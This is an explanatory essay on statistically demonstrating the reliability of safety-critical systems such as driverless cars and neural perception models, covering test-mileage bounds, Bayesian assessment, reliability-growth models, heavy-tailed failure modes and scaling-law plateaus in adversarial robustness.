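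They concede that total ignorance is unrealistic, so they also worked out what an observer would need to believe before the test. Suppose the requirement is even odds of surviving a million hours and the test lasts only 1,000. In one of their solutions, the observer must already give the system a 46% chance of surviving a million hours, so passing the test raises that chance by only four percentage points.

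The strong belief therefore has to come from somewhere else, and Littlewood and Strigini doubt that any available evidence can supply it. People usually cite a good development process. If a process has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has an 8% chance of missing its target. A mathematical proof covers only a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Improving an old, trusted design in small steps works for many machines, but a bad fix can make software worse by any amount. Combining these kinds of evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

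The British nuclear industry's guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plant designers had to get any further safety from other measures. This limit looks sensible given what testing can show. By the rule of three, 30,000 demands without a failure would support that failure rate.

The limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence a team can collect about it and the money available for testing. Writers have often taken an earlier paper by Littlewood and Strigini to set a universal limit of about 10⁻⁴, but the two rejected that reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011).

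### Deaths per mile

The death rate for human driving is an easier target than 10⁻⁹ per hour, and the United States measures it every year. In 2013, it was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. They would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. A hundred cars driving round the clock at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

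A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers should expect three deaths over that distance, so it would probably fail the test. Passing would show only that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. Showing that it is 20% better requires a longer test. Over five billion miles, human drivers would have about 54 deaths and the better fleet about 43. Chance alone moves a count of 43 up or down by about its square root, between six and seven, so the gap of 11 is just wide enough for 95% confidence. But a fleet that really is 20% better has only an even chance of producing a low enough count. To raise that chance to 80%, the fleet must drive more than 11 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars 518 years. For a 5% improvement, it must drive 215 billion miles.

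| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that rate equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

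The figures in the injury and crash columns are much more manageable. But a fleet could have few collisions and still have unusually many fatal ones, so a low crash rate is weak evidence about deaths.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Chambers (2025) quotes Derek Jones asking why the fleet should have only a hundred cars. Jones calculates that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. At that pace, 275 million miles would take under six months. Strigini replies in the same post that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to decide whether to allow mass use before it begins, when no such fleet exists. Both points seem right. A large fleet makes the mileage attainable, but passengers and pedestrians would be part of the test for the first few hundred million miles.

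### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors know more about a car than its mileage before it goes on the road, so requiring 275 million miles may be excessive. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test, then raises or lowers each probability according to how well that rate explains the results. Many different rates explain a failure-free record almost equally well, so the conclusion depends on the exact shape of the initial distribution, which few assessors could defend.

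Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to specify less. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) applies a version of it to driverless cars. The assessor states a level of confidence, θ, that the true death rate is no higher than an engineering goal, ε. The assessor also sets a lower limit on the rate for any car, say 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, because tyres and engines sometimes fail at speed.

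Infinitely many starting curves are consistent with these two statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence at the end. For a record without deaths, that curve consists of two spikes. One puts probability θ exactly at the goal ε, and the other puts probability 1 − θ at p, the limit the assessor hopes to show the rate is below. The second spike sits at p because driving without deaths would more easily rule out any higher rate.

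Each clean mile then moves a little probability from the bad spike to the good one. After n miles, the odds in favour of the good spike are

θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n).

In the example of Zhao and colleagues, p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the goal is a hundredth of that. Confidence of 95% that the system meets the goal means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts at 90% has odds of 9 to 1 and must multiply them by only 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9 and must multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million. The formula gives roughly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million for an assessor who starts at about 50%.

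The saving comes almost entirely from the 90%, and the 69 million miles add only five percentage points. An assessor could defend a figure like 90% if a simple, conventionally checked safety system monitors the learned components and most similar systems have turned out well. For the network itself, *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposes deriving the starting belief from work done during development, such as formal checks that small changes to an image do not alter the answer. The paper lists how to turn such checks into a number as unfinished research, so a high θ for a neural network is still mostly opinion.

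The method is also strict in ways a developer may not expect. No amount of clean driving can support a claim of a rate below ε, because the assessor stated no belief about rates below it. A single death also greatly increases the mileage needed. With the same 90% confidence, supporting a limit of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death takes 3.9 billion miles, compared with about one billion with standard starting curves. This is because the least favourable curve after a death puts the 90% at the floor, where even one death is almost impossible, so the death counts heavily against the car.

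### What an update does to the record

All of these calculations assume that the car doesn't change, but developers change their cars constantly. Chambers argues that safe operating hours lose their value whenever a line of code or a network parameter changes, and gives the example of one faulty firewall rule that cut off much of the internet in July 2019. He is right as far as proof is concerned, because the hours were recorded on an earlier version of the car. But applied literally, his rule would discard millions of miles of driving after even a minor change, such as a correction to the route display.

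Zhao and colleagues propose a compromise in which the assessor states a confidence, φ, that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death, and the company wants to make the same claim for the new version.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
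| 80% | 170 million |

The last row requires more miles than the 69 million it took to assess the old version from nothing. The assessor started with 90% confidence that the old version met a very ambitious goal, but has said only that the new one is probably no worse than its predecessor. If the developers can justify the same 90% for the new version directly, they are better off starting the assessment again. When φ is below 100%, a very long clean record for the old version can even raise the mileage that the new one needs, because the old version may have been nearly perfect and the update may have made it worse.

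A φ of 99% is hard to justify. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for processes, a company with no earlier opinion about its updates would reach 80% after three harmless updates in a row, and 99% only after 98. It would also have to know that each one was harmless, which for rare failures takes the same enormous mileage.

Other arguments can justify carrying over some of the record. If a separate safety system catches most dangerous errors and the update doesn't change it, the rate for the whole car may hardly change. But a retrained network makes different mistakes, which the old safety system may not catch. Developers can also confine a change to one part of the system and show that its effects cannot spread. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing systems this way from the start. This is feasible for a braking controller in its own computer, but much less so for a network trained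 end to end. The same reasoning applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city, where φ is the confidence that the new streets are no more dangerous.

### Simulation and the search for rare failures

Simulation can greatly shorten testing. A simulator running a thousand times faster than real time on each of a thousand computers completes three billion hours of testing in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, but noted that doubts then arise about whether the simulated world is accurate and whether the program that marks the answers marks them correctly.

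Doubt about the simulator also limits how low a failure rate engineers can claim. Suppose they think there is a 1% chance that it leaves out something important, such as the way wet asphalt reflects headlights, and that the real failure rate would then be 10⁻⁶ per hour. This possibility alone adds 10⁻⁸ per hour to the failure rate they should expect, which is ten times the aviation limit. More hours of simulation would not reduce this contribution; only comparing the simulator with real roads could.

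Rare-event methods also reduce the number of runs needed. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes one such method, importance sampling, with the example of a car following another whose driver may brake suddenly. Testers first fit a statistical model to a few tests to estimate the boundary between safe and unsafe combinations of speed and distance. They then run far more cases near that boundary than would occur naturally, along with some ordinary ones, and weight each result to correct for this oversampling.

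Suppose one drive in 100,000 includes a dangerous cut-in, and the car crashes in 1% of those. Crashes then happen once in ten million drives, and ordinary simulation would need about that many drives to produce one. If the testers put a cut-in into half of all simulated drives, they see a crash every 200 drives on average. Cut-ins are now 50,000 times more common than in real driving, so the testers weight each crash by 1/50,000, and the estimated crash rate is still one in ten million.

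The correction is accurate only if the assumed frequency of cut-ins is accurate. If cut-ins actually happen once in 10,000 drives, the estimate is ten times too low. The method also doesn't reduce the testing needed for dangers that no one has thought of. In this example, half the drives contain no cut-in, and only those could reveal a failure in ordinary traffic, so the team has half as much evidence about such failures as plain simulation would have given. DNV reports tighter limits on the failure probability than ordinary sampling gave for both a cruise-control system and a small drone, provided the simulator and the assumed frequencies are right.

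### A flat line in the evidence

Suppose two braking systems each run for 10,000 hours. One fails on average once in 100,000 hours, the other once in a billion. The worse one has a 90% chance of running without a failure and the better one is almost certain to, so their results will usually be identical. If neither fails, the rule of three lets us conclude only that each fails less than three times in 10,000 hours on average. Airliners present the same problem. As Strigini points out in his reply to Jones, accident statistics show that most large types have been very safe, but regulators certifying a new type can't tell from its test flights whether it will be an exception.

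Demonstrated reliability can therefore stop rising while true reliability keeps improving. Suppose a company updates its software after every 100,000 hours of driving and restarts its count of hours each time. This schedule prevents the company from ever demonstrating a rate below 3 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, even if each release halves the true rate.

A developer still can't assume that an unproven system is good, because the same flat line would appear if the releases had stopped improving at 10⁻⁶. A flat line is evidence of a plateau only if the tests still produce failures. If a team sees about 30 failures in every 10,000 hours, release after release, the lack of progress is real, whatever the cause. But when the tests produce no failures, they are too short to measure the failure rate, and the team can't tell from that record whether its system has stopped improving.

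## How reliability grows through repair, and how to tell that growth has stopped

When tests produce failures, a team can find the cause of each one, repair it and test again. Engineers call the resulting fall in the failure rate reliability growth, and since the 1960s they have modelled it to predict how much more testing a product needs. Their models treat a product as a collection of failure modes, each a distinct way of failing that a repair can target. This description suits mechanical parts such as valves better than neural networks, but it helps to distinguish the reasons a failure rate might stop falling.

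### The Duane and Crow-AMSAA models

In 1964, J. T. Duane studied the test records of complex aircraft accessories whose makers repaired faults as testing went on. After each failure, Duane divided the total hours of testing so far by the number of failures so far, which gives the cumulative mean time between failures. On a graph of this average against test time, with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lay close to a straight line. A straight line on such a graph means that the mean time between failures rises as a power of the total test time T:

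mean time between failures = k × T^α

The constant k sets the starting level. Engineers call the slope of the line, α, the growth rate. If α is zero, the repairs are not improving reliability.

Because α is normally well below 1, each further gain takes more testing than the last. To multiply the mean time between failures by ten, a team must multiply its test time by 10^(1/α), which is 10^2.5, or about 316, when α = 0.4. A team that reached its present level after 1,000 hours of testing would need about 316,000 hours to raise that mean time tenfold, and 100 million hours to raise it a hundredfold.

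NIST's *Duane plots*, a page in the US standards institute's online statistics handbook, puts the slope between 0.3 and 0.6 for virtually all improvement programmes. A slope of 0.3 describes a minimally effective programme, in which a tenfold gain takes about 2,150 times as much testing. A slope of 0.6 is close to the best that anyone achieves, and the same gain then takes 46 times as much. The US Department of Defense's 2011 handbook on reliability growth, *MIL HDBK 189C*, gives a mean of only 0.34 for past military systems that run for hours or miles rather than firing once. At that slope, a tenfold gain takes almost 900 times as much testing.

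NIST works through a test of 1,500 hours with eight failures, the first after 33 hours and the last after 1,499. The cumulative mean time between failures is about 188 hours, but this average includes early failures whose causes the team has since repaired, so it understates the product's present reliability. If the power law holds, the present mean time between failures is the cumulative one divided by 1 − α, where α is the slope. The slope in this test is 0.437, which gives a present mean of about 333 hours.

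Growth slows because testing finds the most frequent failure modes first, and each later repair removes a rarer one. ReliaSoft's *Reliability Growth and Repairable System Analysis Reference*, a software manual, points out that if every repair works, each recorded failure is the first appearance of a new mode. The growth curve then shows how fast the team is discovering modes, and its shape depends on how many rare modes exist.

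Crow turned Duane's line into a statistical model in 1974, and the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA) popularised it. In the Crow-AMSAA model, failures occur at random, but their average rate falls in proportion to T^(−α). Engineers can therefore calculate the statistical uncertainty in an estimate and test whether a failure record fits a power law.

The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a review of American defence practice, finds the model convenient but unrealistic in some respects. In the model, reliability rises smoothly even while nobody is changing anything, but real products improve in steps, when someone repairs them. The model also assumes that only the product changes between tests. If a team tests first in the cold and then in the heat, the product's failure rate may rise even though it has fewer faults.

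A power law also has no upper limit. The formula gives a finite amount of testing that will reach any target, which can't be right for a product with faults that nobody can repair.

### Growth potential

The US Department of Defense also describes a model in which growth has a limit. Suppose a product starts with a mean time between failures of M_I hours, so its failure rate is 1/M_I per hour. Engineers will repair some failure modes if they turn up, and leave others alone because a repair would cost too much or isn't feasible. Let MS be the share of the initial failure rate that comes from modes they would repair. Let d be the mean fix effectiveness, the average fraction of a mode's failure rate that a repair removes.

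Once the team has found and repaired every mode that it is willing to repair, the modes it left alone still cause failures at a rate of (1 − MS)/M_I. The repaired modes also cause some, because the repairs are imperfect, at a rate of MS × (1 − d)/M_I. Adding the two gives (1 − MS × d)/M_I. The mean time between failures is the reciprocal of that rate, and engineers call it the growth potential:

M_GP = M_I / (1 − MS × d)

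For a product that starts at 100 hours, with MS = 0.95 and d = 0.8, repairs can remove 76% of the failure rate. The remaining 24% limits the product to about 417 hours, however long the team tests. This limit depends heavily on how well the repairs work.

| Mean fix effectiveness | Limit for the same product (hours) |
|---|---|
| 0.55, the lowest average in the handbook's historical range | 209 |
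| 0.70, the historical mean | 299 |
| 0.80 | 417 |
| 0.85, the highest average in that range | 519 |
| 1.00, perfect repairs | 2,000 |

The historical figures describe military equipment, and according to the handbook, software repairs may work better. The National Research Council warns that engineers often take fix effectiveness from expert opinion, which limits the trust that projections based on it deserve. In this example, raising d from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts the limit from 417 hours to 690, so a slight overestimate of fix effectiveness can make the projected limit much too high.

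While testing continues, failures from modes that nobody has found yet add to those in the formula. In the handbook's model, their rate falls in proportion to 1/(1 + βt), where t is test time and β reflects how quickly testing uncovers modes, so the system approaches its limit slowly. In the 417-hour example, reaching 80% of the limit takes about three times as much testing as reaching 60%, and reaching 95% takes about five times as much as reaching 80%. The handbook advises setting a goal between 60% and 80% of the growth potential, but the goal in its own worked example is higher. There, a system with the same MS and d starts at 25 hours and has a potential of 104 hours and a goal of 90, which is 86% of the potential.

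Growth potential is a ceiling set by the repair process, so a team that has stopped at 417 hours may be able to go further by repairing failure modes it had decided to leave, or by making better repairs.

### Koopman's heavy tail

The growth-potential formula assumes that testing will eventually find every failure mode. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) gives an example in which reliability hardly improves even though every repair is perfect, because testing finds so few of the modes.

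Two driverless cars each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles on average. For one car, the surprises come in 100 kinds, each turning up once every 100 million miles. For the other, they come in 100,000 kinds, each turning up once every 100 billion miles. Both teams test for a billion miles and repair everything they see.

If a kind of surprise occurs at a rate of r per mile, the chance that it has not appeared after n miles is e^(−rn). For the car with 100 kinds, rn is 10, so each kind has a chance of only about 1 in 22,000 of not having appeared. The team has almost certainly seen and repaired all of them. For the car with 100,000 kinds, rn is 0.01, and 99% of the kinds have not appeared yet. The team has repaired about 1,000 of them, but each repair removes only a hundred-thousandth of the original failure rate, so the car now goes about 1.01 million miles between surprises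 instead of 1 million.

Doubling the distance between surprises would take 50 repairs and 69 million miles of testing for the car with 100 kinds of surprise, and 50,000 repairs and 69 billion miles for the other car. Before any repairs, both teams would have counted about 1,000 surprises per billion miles, so neither could tell from the failure rate alone which car is easier to improve.

Real roads presumably produce a mixture of common and rare surprises. Suppose a car initially meets one surprise every million miles, with half of the surprises coming from 100 common kinds and half from 100,000 rare ones. After a billion miles of testing with perfect repairs, it would go about 2 million miles between surprises. After ten billion miles, it would go only about 2.1 million. Its developers would see rapid progress followed by a long plateau, which they could easily mistake for a permanent limit,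 even though every repair had worked.

Whether driving has such a heavy tail is an open question, and Koopman's slide on the subject puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". There must be many possible surprises, and the rare ones must carry a large share of the total risk. Koopman argues in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a blog post from the same year, that if this is so, repeatedly driving, failing and fixing may never make a car safe enough. He concludes that a car must cope with situations its developers never anticipated, and must be able to detect when it is in one.

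### How retraining departs from these models

In Koopman's arithmetic, surprises are of the same "kind" if a single repair fixes them all. If engineers had to write a separate rule for every unusual costume a pedestrian might wear, each costume would be its own kind. But if retraining on a few hundred costumes leads a network to recognise people by shape and movement, the same repair may also fix its failures on thousands of other costumes.

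Suppose each repair to the car with 100,000 kinds of surprises also cured 99 related kinds. The surprises would then fall into 1,000 groups, each appearing once every billion miles. A billion miles of testing would find about 63% of the groups, and the car would go 2.7 million miles between surprises rather than 1.01 million. If each repair cured 1,000 kinds, the car would be as easy to improve as the one that started with 100 kinds. The heavy-tail ceiling is therefore much lower for a team whose repairs cure only the surprises it has seen than for one whose repairs generalise. Growth models can't show how many kinds each repair cures, so that number has to come from experiments.

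Retraining can also fail to fix the problem it targets. A developer who adds examples to a training set learns what changed only by testing the result, whereas a mechanic can inspect a new valve. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after software updates meant to prevent it. In the growth-potential formula, a failed repair has a fix effectiveness near zero, and a few failed repairs among the most frequent failure modes lower the reliability limit considerably.

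Retraining can also cause new failures, which the US Department of Defense's planning model explicitly assumes will not happen. This matters more as a product gets better. Early in a programme, a repair might remove a failure that happens every thousand miles, and nobody would notice if it also introduced one that happens every billion miles. But repairing one of Koopman's rare surprises removes only one event per 100 billion miles, so a retrained network that added one new failure per billion miles would cancel the benefit of 100 such repairs. If the side effects of retraining stay about the same size while the benefits shrink, reliability stops growing when the two are equal.

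In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) count retraining as a repair and accept that a system's updates to itself can degrade its existing abilities. They recommend giving each self-update its own version number, testing it independently, and comparing failure records from before and after it. Measuring how often updates do harm would require field records that link every failure to the distance driven, the software version and the repair. They find that no public collection of such records exists yet.

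### Three checks for a stall

A stall is a period in which more effort of the same kind no longer measurably lowers the failure rate. Checking for one requires a record of failures, the number of hours or miles over which they occurred, and reasonably constant test conditions. Even then, no single check is enough to identify a stall.

The Laplace trend test asks whether failures came earlier in the test than they would have by chance. If the failure rate is constant, the failure times spread evenly over the test, and their average is close to the midpoint. If the product is improving, more of the failures come early and the average is lower. For n failures at an average time of t̄ in a test of length T, the statistic is

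U = (t̄ − T/2) / (T × √(1/(12n)))

The denominator is how far chance alone typically moves the average from the midpoint. A product that isn't improving gives a value below about −1.64 only 5% of the time, so engineers usually treat such a value as evidence of growth.

Suppose 12 failures occur in a 1,200-hour test, at an average time of 480 hours. The midpoint is 600 hours and the denominator is 100, so U is −1.2. A product with a constant failure rate would produce a U this low about 12% of the time, so the evidence is too weak to show growth.

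The record does not show that growth has stopped. Failures came on average 40% of the way through the test, as they would under a power law with a slope of one third, which is close to the average for past military systems. The record is therefore typical of an ordinary, successful programme, but it contains too few failures to prove growth. With the same average position, the team would need about 23. NIST's example of a product whose reliability is growing, with eight failures in 1,500 hours, also falls short of proving growth, with a U of about −1.1. Minitab's *What is a trend test?*, a help page for statistical software, cautions that a power law may still be appropriate when the test finds no trend.

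The opposite mistake is to run the test over too long a period. Suppose a product fails 30 times in its first 1,000 hours and then 10 times in each of the next three 1,000-hour periods. U for the whole record is about −3.4, which is strong evidence of growth, although the failure rate has not improved in the last 3,000 hours. To detect a stall, a team has to test the recent period separately, which leaves fewer failures to work with.

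Companies that test driverless cars in California must report disengagements, in which the car leaves autonomous mode because its software cannot continue or the safety driver takes over. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) fitted growth models to car-level data on these events from the two years to November 2019, adjusting for mileage. The estimated disengagement rate fell at Waymo, Cruise and Pony AI but not at Zoox. Pan and colleagues analysed the same events by company and month, and also found improvement at Cruise, of about 7% a month, and at Pony AI, of about 14%.

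For Waymo, however, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the trend from zero. Its disengagement rate fell by an estimated 2% a month, but its monthly counts had twice the variance that purely random failures would produce, so the margin of error was wide. Their figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 70% to a rise of nearly 30% over the two years. They sensibly conclude that Waymo's record supports further monitoring rather than a report of progress. It doesn't support a report of a stall either. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the disengagement rate isn't an indicator of safety.

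Another check is the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of failures. This estimate distinguishes Koopman's two cars well before a billion miles. After 100 million miles without repairs, each car has had about 100 surprises. In the car with 100 kinds of surprise, about 37 kinds have appeared exactly once, so the estimate is about 37%. In the car with 100,000 kinds, almost every surprise has been the only one of its kind, so the estimate is close to 100%.

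The estimate also shows how much repairs can reduce the failure rate. If 99% of that rate comes from failure modes nobody has seen, perfect repairs of all the known modes can remove only 1% of it. For the same reason, the US Department of Defense recommends tracking how often new modes appear. A team that knows of 20 failure modes can't tell from that number alone whether they cause 9% or 90% of the repairable failures. If new modes have almost stopped appearing, the share is probably high.

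The team has to calculate this share from a period without repairs, because successful repairs prevent repeats and make every failure look new. It should also settle its failure categories before it starts counting, because finer categories produce more kinds seen only once. One analyst might file two missed pedestrians together under "poor visibility", while another files them separately under "low sun" and "dark coat".

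The last check is how often repaired failure modes return. If a mode caused 20 failures in the 10,000 hours before its repair and four in the next 10,000, the repair's effectiveness was about 0.8. This estimate works for frequent modes but can be badly misleading for rare ones.

Suppose the team with 100,000 kinds of surprise repairs the 1,000 or so that it saw in a billion miles, but none of the repairs work. Each of those kinds still has a 1% chance of appearing in the next billion miles, so about ten return. A manager who compared ten with 1,000 would calculate a fix effectiveness of 99%. The manager should instead compare ten with the number of returns expected from useless repairs, which can be estimated from the share of modes seen only once. If 99% of failures are new, then about ten of the next 1,000 would be repeats even without any repair. Ten returns therefore suggest that the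 repairs did nothing, while none would be good evidence that they worked.

If the failure rate has stopped falling, sorting the recent failures by their history can show why.

| What most recent failures are | Likely reason for the stall |
|---|---|
| Kinds that nobody had seen before | A heavy tail of rare modes |
| Kinds that the team had repaired | Ineffective repairs |
| Known kinds that the team chose to leave | Too few modes selected for repair |
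| Kinds that first appear after an update | Repairs that cause new failures |

A new kind of failure could belong in either the top or the bottom row. To find out which, developers can replay the recorded sensor data through the previous version of the software. If that version handles the scene correctly, the update probably caused the failure.

The National Research Council describes defence programmes in which reliability stopped improving well below its target while the number of new failure modes kept rising. That pattern could come from a heavy tail, from repairs that cause new failures, or from a poor design with many ordinary faults. Each cause needs a different response. More testing of the same kind would help the poorly designed product but would do little against a heavy tail.

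### Curves with and without a floor

Engineers would like to predict a limit before they reach it, by fitting a curve to the failures so far and extending it. For learned components, the curve may need a floor, a failure rate that repairs never get below. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) point out in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* that AI algorithms may contain errors that nobody can remove, so the usual assumption that software approaches perfect reliability may not hold for them. They cite Bastani and Chen's 1990 model, which adds together two independent streams of failures, one whose rate falls over time and one whose rate stays fixed.

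A failure rate that keeps falling toward zero and one that levels off at a floor can look the same for a long time. Suppose one product's failure rate, in failures per 1,000 hours, follows an ordinary power law, 10 × t^(−0.4), where t is the amount of testing in thousands of hours. Another product's rate is 1 + 9 × t^(−0.48), so it can never fall below one failure per 1,000 hours.

| Hours of testing | Failures per 1,000 hours, no floor | Failures per 1,000 hours, with floor |
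|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2,000 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| 5,000 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 100,000 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.63 | 1.3 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.25 | 1.1 |

In the first 10,000 hours, the products would fail about 66 and 67 times respectively. Chance typically moves such counts by about eight, so no statistical method could tell the products apart. In the next 90,000 hours, they would fail about 198 and 222 times. The gap is 24 and chance typically accounts for 14, so the evidence would still be inconclusive. The difference would be plain only after several hundred thousand hours. By then, the product without a floor would have reached a rate of one failure per 1,000 hours, which the other will never reach. Measured scaling curves, which plot a model's error against the amount of training data, present the same difficulty.

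A fitted floor isn't necessarily a real one either. The car with a mixture of common and rare surprises would match Bastani and Chen's model almost perfectly for billions of miles. But the model's fixed stream would consist of rare surprises that developers could in principle repair, and a method that repaired them in large groups would bring the failure rate below the fitted floor.

Choosing among established growth models doesn't solve the problem. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applied eight models to 528 Waymo disengagements over 51 months. Their forecasts differed, and most of the models were systematically too optimistic or too pessimistic. After a correction based on each model's past errors, four gave similar medians of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. The Goel-Okumoto model remained too optimistic. It assumes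 a limited number of equally frequent faults, like those of Koopman's car with 100 kinds of surprise, so it tends to predict that the faults will soon run out.

Forecasts of the next disengagement are useful for planning tests, since failures are frequent enough to check the forecasts. Longer forecasts are much less trustworthy. The National Research Council's panel opposed using growth models to predict future reliability without thorough validation, and expected validation to show regularly that the models can't predict beyond the very near future. The latest update matters most for safety, but if it has made the car much worse, even a forecast from a model with an excellent record won't change until the next failure.

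## Laboratory experiments on perception and driving models

A failure record from the road mixes the effects of software changes, routes and weather. In a laboratory, researchers can train dozens of models that differ only in size or in amount of training data, then give them all the same test. This makes it easier to see whether errors are approaching a floor, and sometimes what causes the floor.

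### Distorted pictures and the missing edge

In 2020, Lohn tested five image classifiers on 1,000 pictures distorted in ten ways, at ten strengths each. He wanted to know whether the networks were brittle, meaning they worked well up to some limit and badly beyond it. A sharp limit would be useful because a car could switch the network off on reaching it. Performance generally fell gradually as the pictures became less like the training data, but it sometimes fell suddenly.

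When a network's performance declines gradually, its operational design domain has no natural boundary. If the network gets slightly worse with every extra millimetre of rain, any cut-off either allows some additional errors or excludes conditions in which the network is still useful.

"Gradual" here also refers to accuracy measured in whole percentages. The most lenient aviation grade in Lohn's comparison allows about three errors in 100 million images. The error rate of a network that met this grade could rise 30,000-fold before a test on 1,000 images would show even one error on average, so the accuracy curve would still look flat long after the network had stopped being safe.

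Later work found that robustness to altered images improves slowly as models and datasets grow. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The alterations included random noise, masks, image corruptions and changes of style. Ten times as much training data reduced the share of alterations that fooled a model by 3.2% on average, while a model ten times larger reduced it by 13.4%. At that rate, moving from the smallest dataset to the largest, which is about 18,000 times bigger, would reduce the share by only 13 or 14%. Some models trained on carefully selected images beat others trained on far more. The 36 models differed in many ways at once, so these averages are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

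Small changes in conditions can also make performance collapse. The National Academies describe a racing drone that learned its course by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the track changed slightly, human champions beat the drone easily. The National Academies also report that models trained on images from one make of hospital scanner lose accuracy on images from another.

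No theory rules out such collapses. Dietterich (2025) points out that learning theory gives guarantees only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and that errors can be arbitrarily large where those data are sparse. A developer therefore can't assume that the gradual declines Lohn found under ten distortions will also hold for a new city or a new camera.

### Curves that level off above zero

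To study how errors fall with scale, researchers train many models and fit a formula to the results. They usually measure loss, a score that rises when a model gives the correct answer a low probability. A common formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model and D is the number of training examples. Researchers estimate the other values from the results. As N and D grow, the two fractions shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E, which researchers call the irreducible error.

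Suppose a model is so large that its error depends only on the amount of data, and the error is 2% + 8%/√D, where D is the number of examples in millions. The error is 10% with a million examples, 2.8% with 100 million, and 2.08% with ten billion. The first hundredfold increase in data lowers the error by 7.2 percentage points, and the next lowers it by only 0.72.

"Irreducible" means only that more of the same data and larger models of the same kind won't remove the error. Several problems can make an error curve level off, and each requires a different experiment.

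| Cause | Example | What would lower the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | An annotator overlooked a pedestrian whom the network found | Checking the labels again |
| Missing information | A parked van hides a child | Another sensor, or a view from a moment earlier |
| Limited data | The training set contains few wheelchairs | New and different examples |
| The method | The network misses a cue that is present in its data | A different design or way of training |

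A shortage of data can affect the fitted value of E, even though the formula gives limited data its own term, B/D^β. If a team adds near-copies of the same scenes to its dataset, D grows but the model learns little new, and the fitted curve levels off too early.

Wrong labels in a test set also hide progress. Suppose 3% of the labels in a yes-or-no pedestrian test are wrong, and a network makes mistakes on 1% of pictures, independently of the wrong labels. Its measured error is 3.94%, because nearly every wrong label counts as a mistake by the network. If the developers halve its true error, the measured error falls only to 3.47%, a reduction of 12%.

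### The adversarial robustness plateau

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. The most popular test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the network still classifies correctly after AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the training pictures and teach the network to classify the altered versions correctly.

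Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted scaling formulas to this problem. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million artificial images of varying quality. They used the formulas to choose efficient combinations of network size and data. Their best network reached 73.71% robust accuracy, up from the previous record of about 71%.

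The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with unlimited pictures of perfect quality. Approaching that level is impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. Training their best network took a little over 10²¹, roughly a billionth as many.

To understand the plateau, the researchers examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures that their best network got wrong under attack. Three members of the team and OpenAI's GPT-4 classified these altered pictures. The three people averaged about 64% accuracy. The team judged that 727 of the pictures no longer fitted their labels, because the attack had removed any clear object or produced a convincing picture of something else.

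The test itself creates the label errors on these 727 pictures, which account for 7.3 of the 26.3 percentage points by which the network falls short of a perfect score. The other 19 points are failures on pictures that people or GPT-4 could still recognise, so the network could improve by that much before it reaches the limit set by the labels. Without the 727 pictures, its robust accuracy is 79.49%.

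The comparison with people is rough. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated average human accuracy at 90.46%, but they assumed that people would correctly classify all 7,371 pictures that the network got right. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, and attacks designed to fool people might have lowered the human score. The close match between the human estimate and the predicted plateau could be partly luck.

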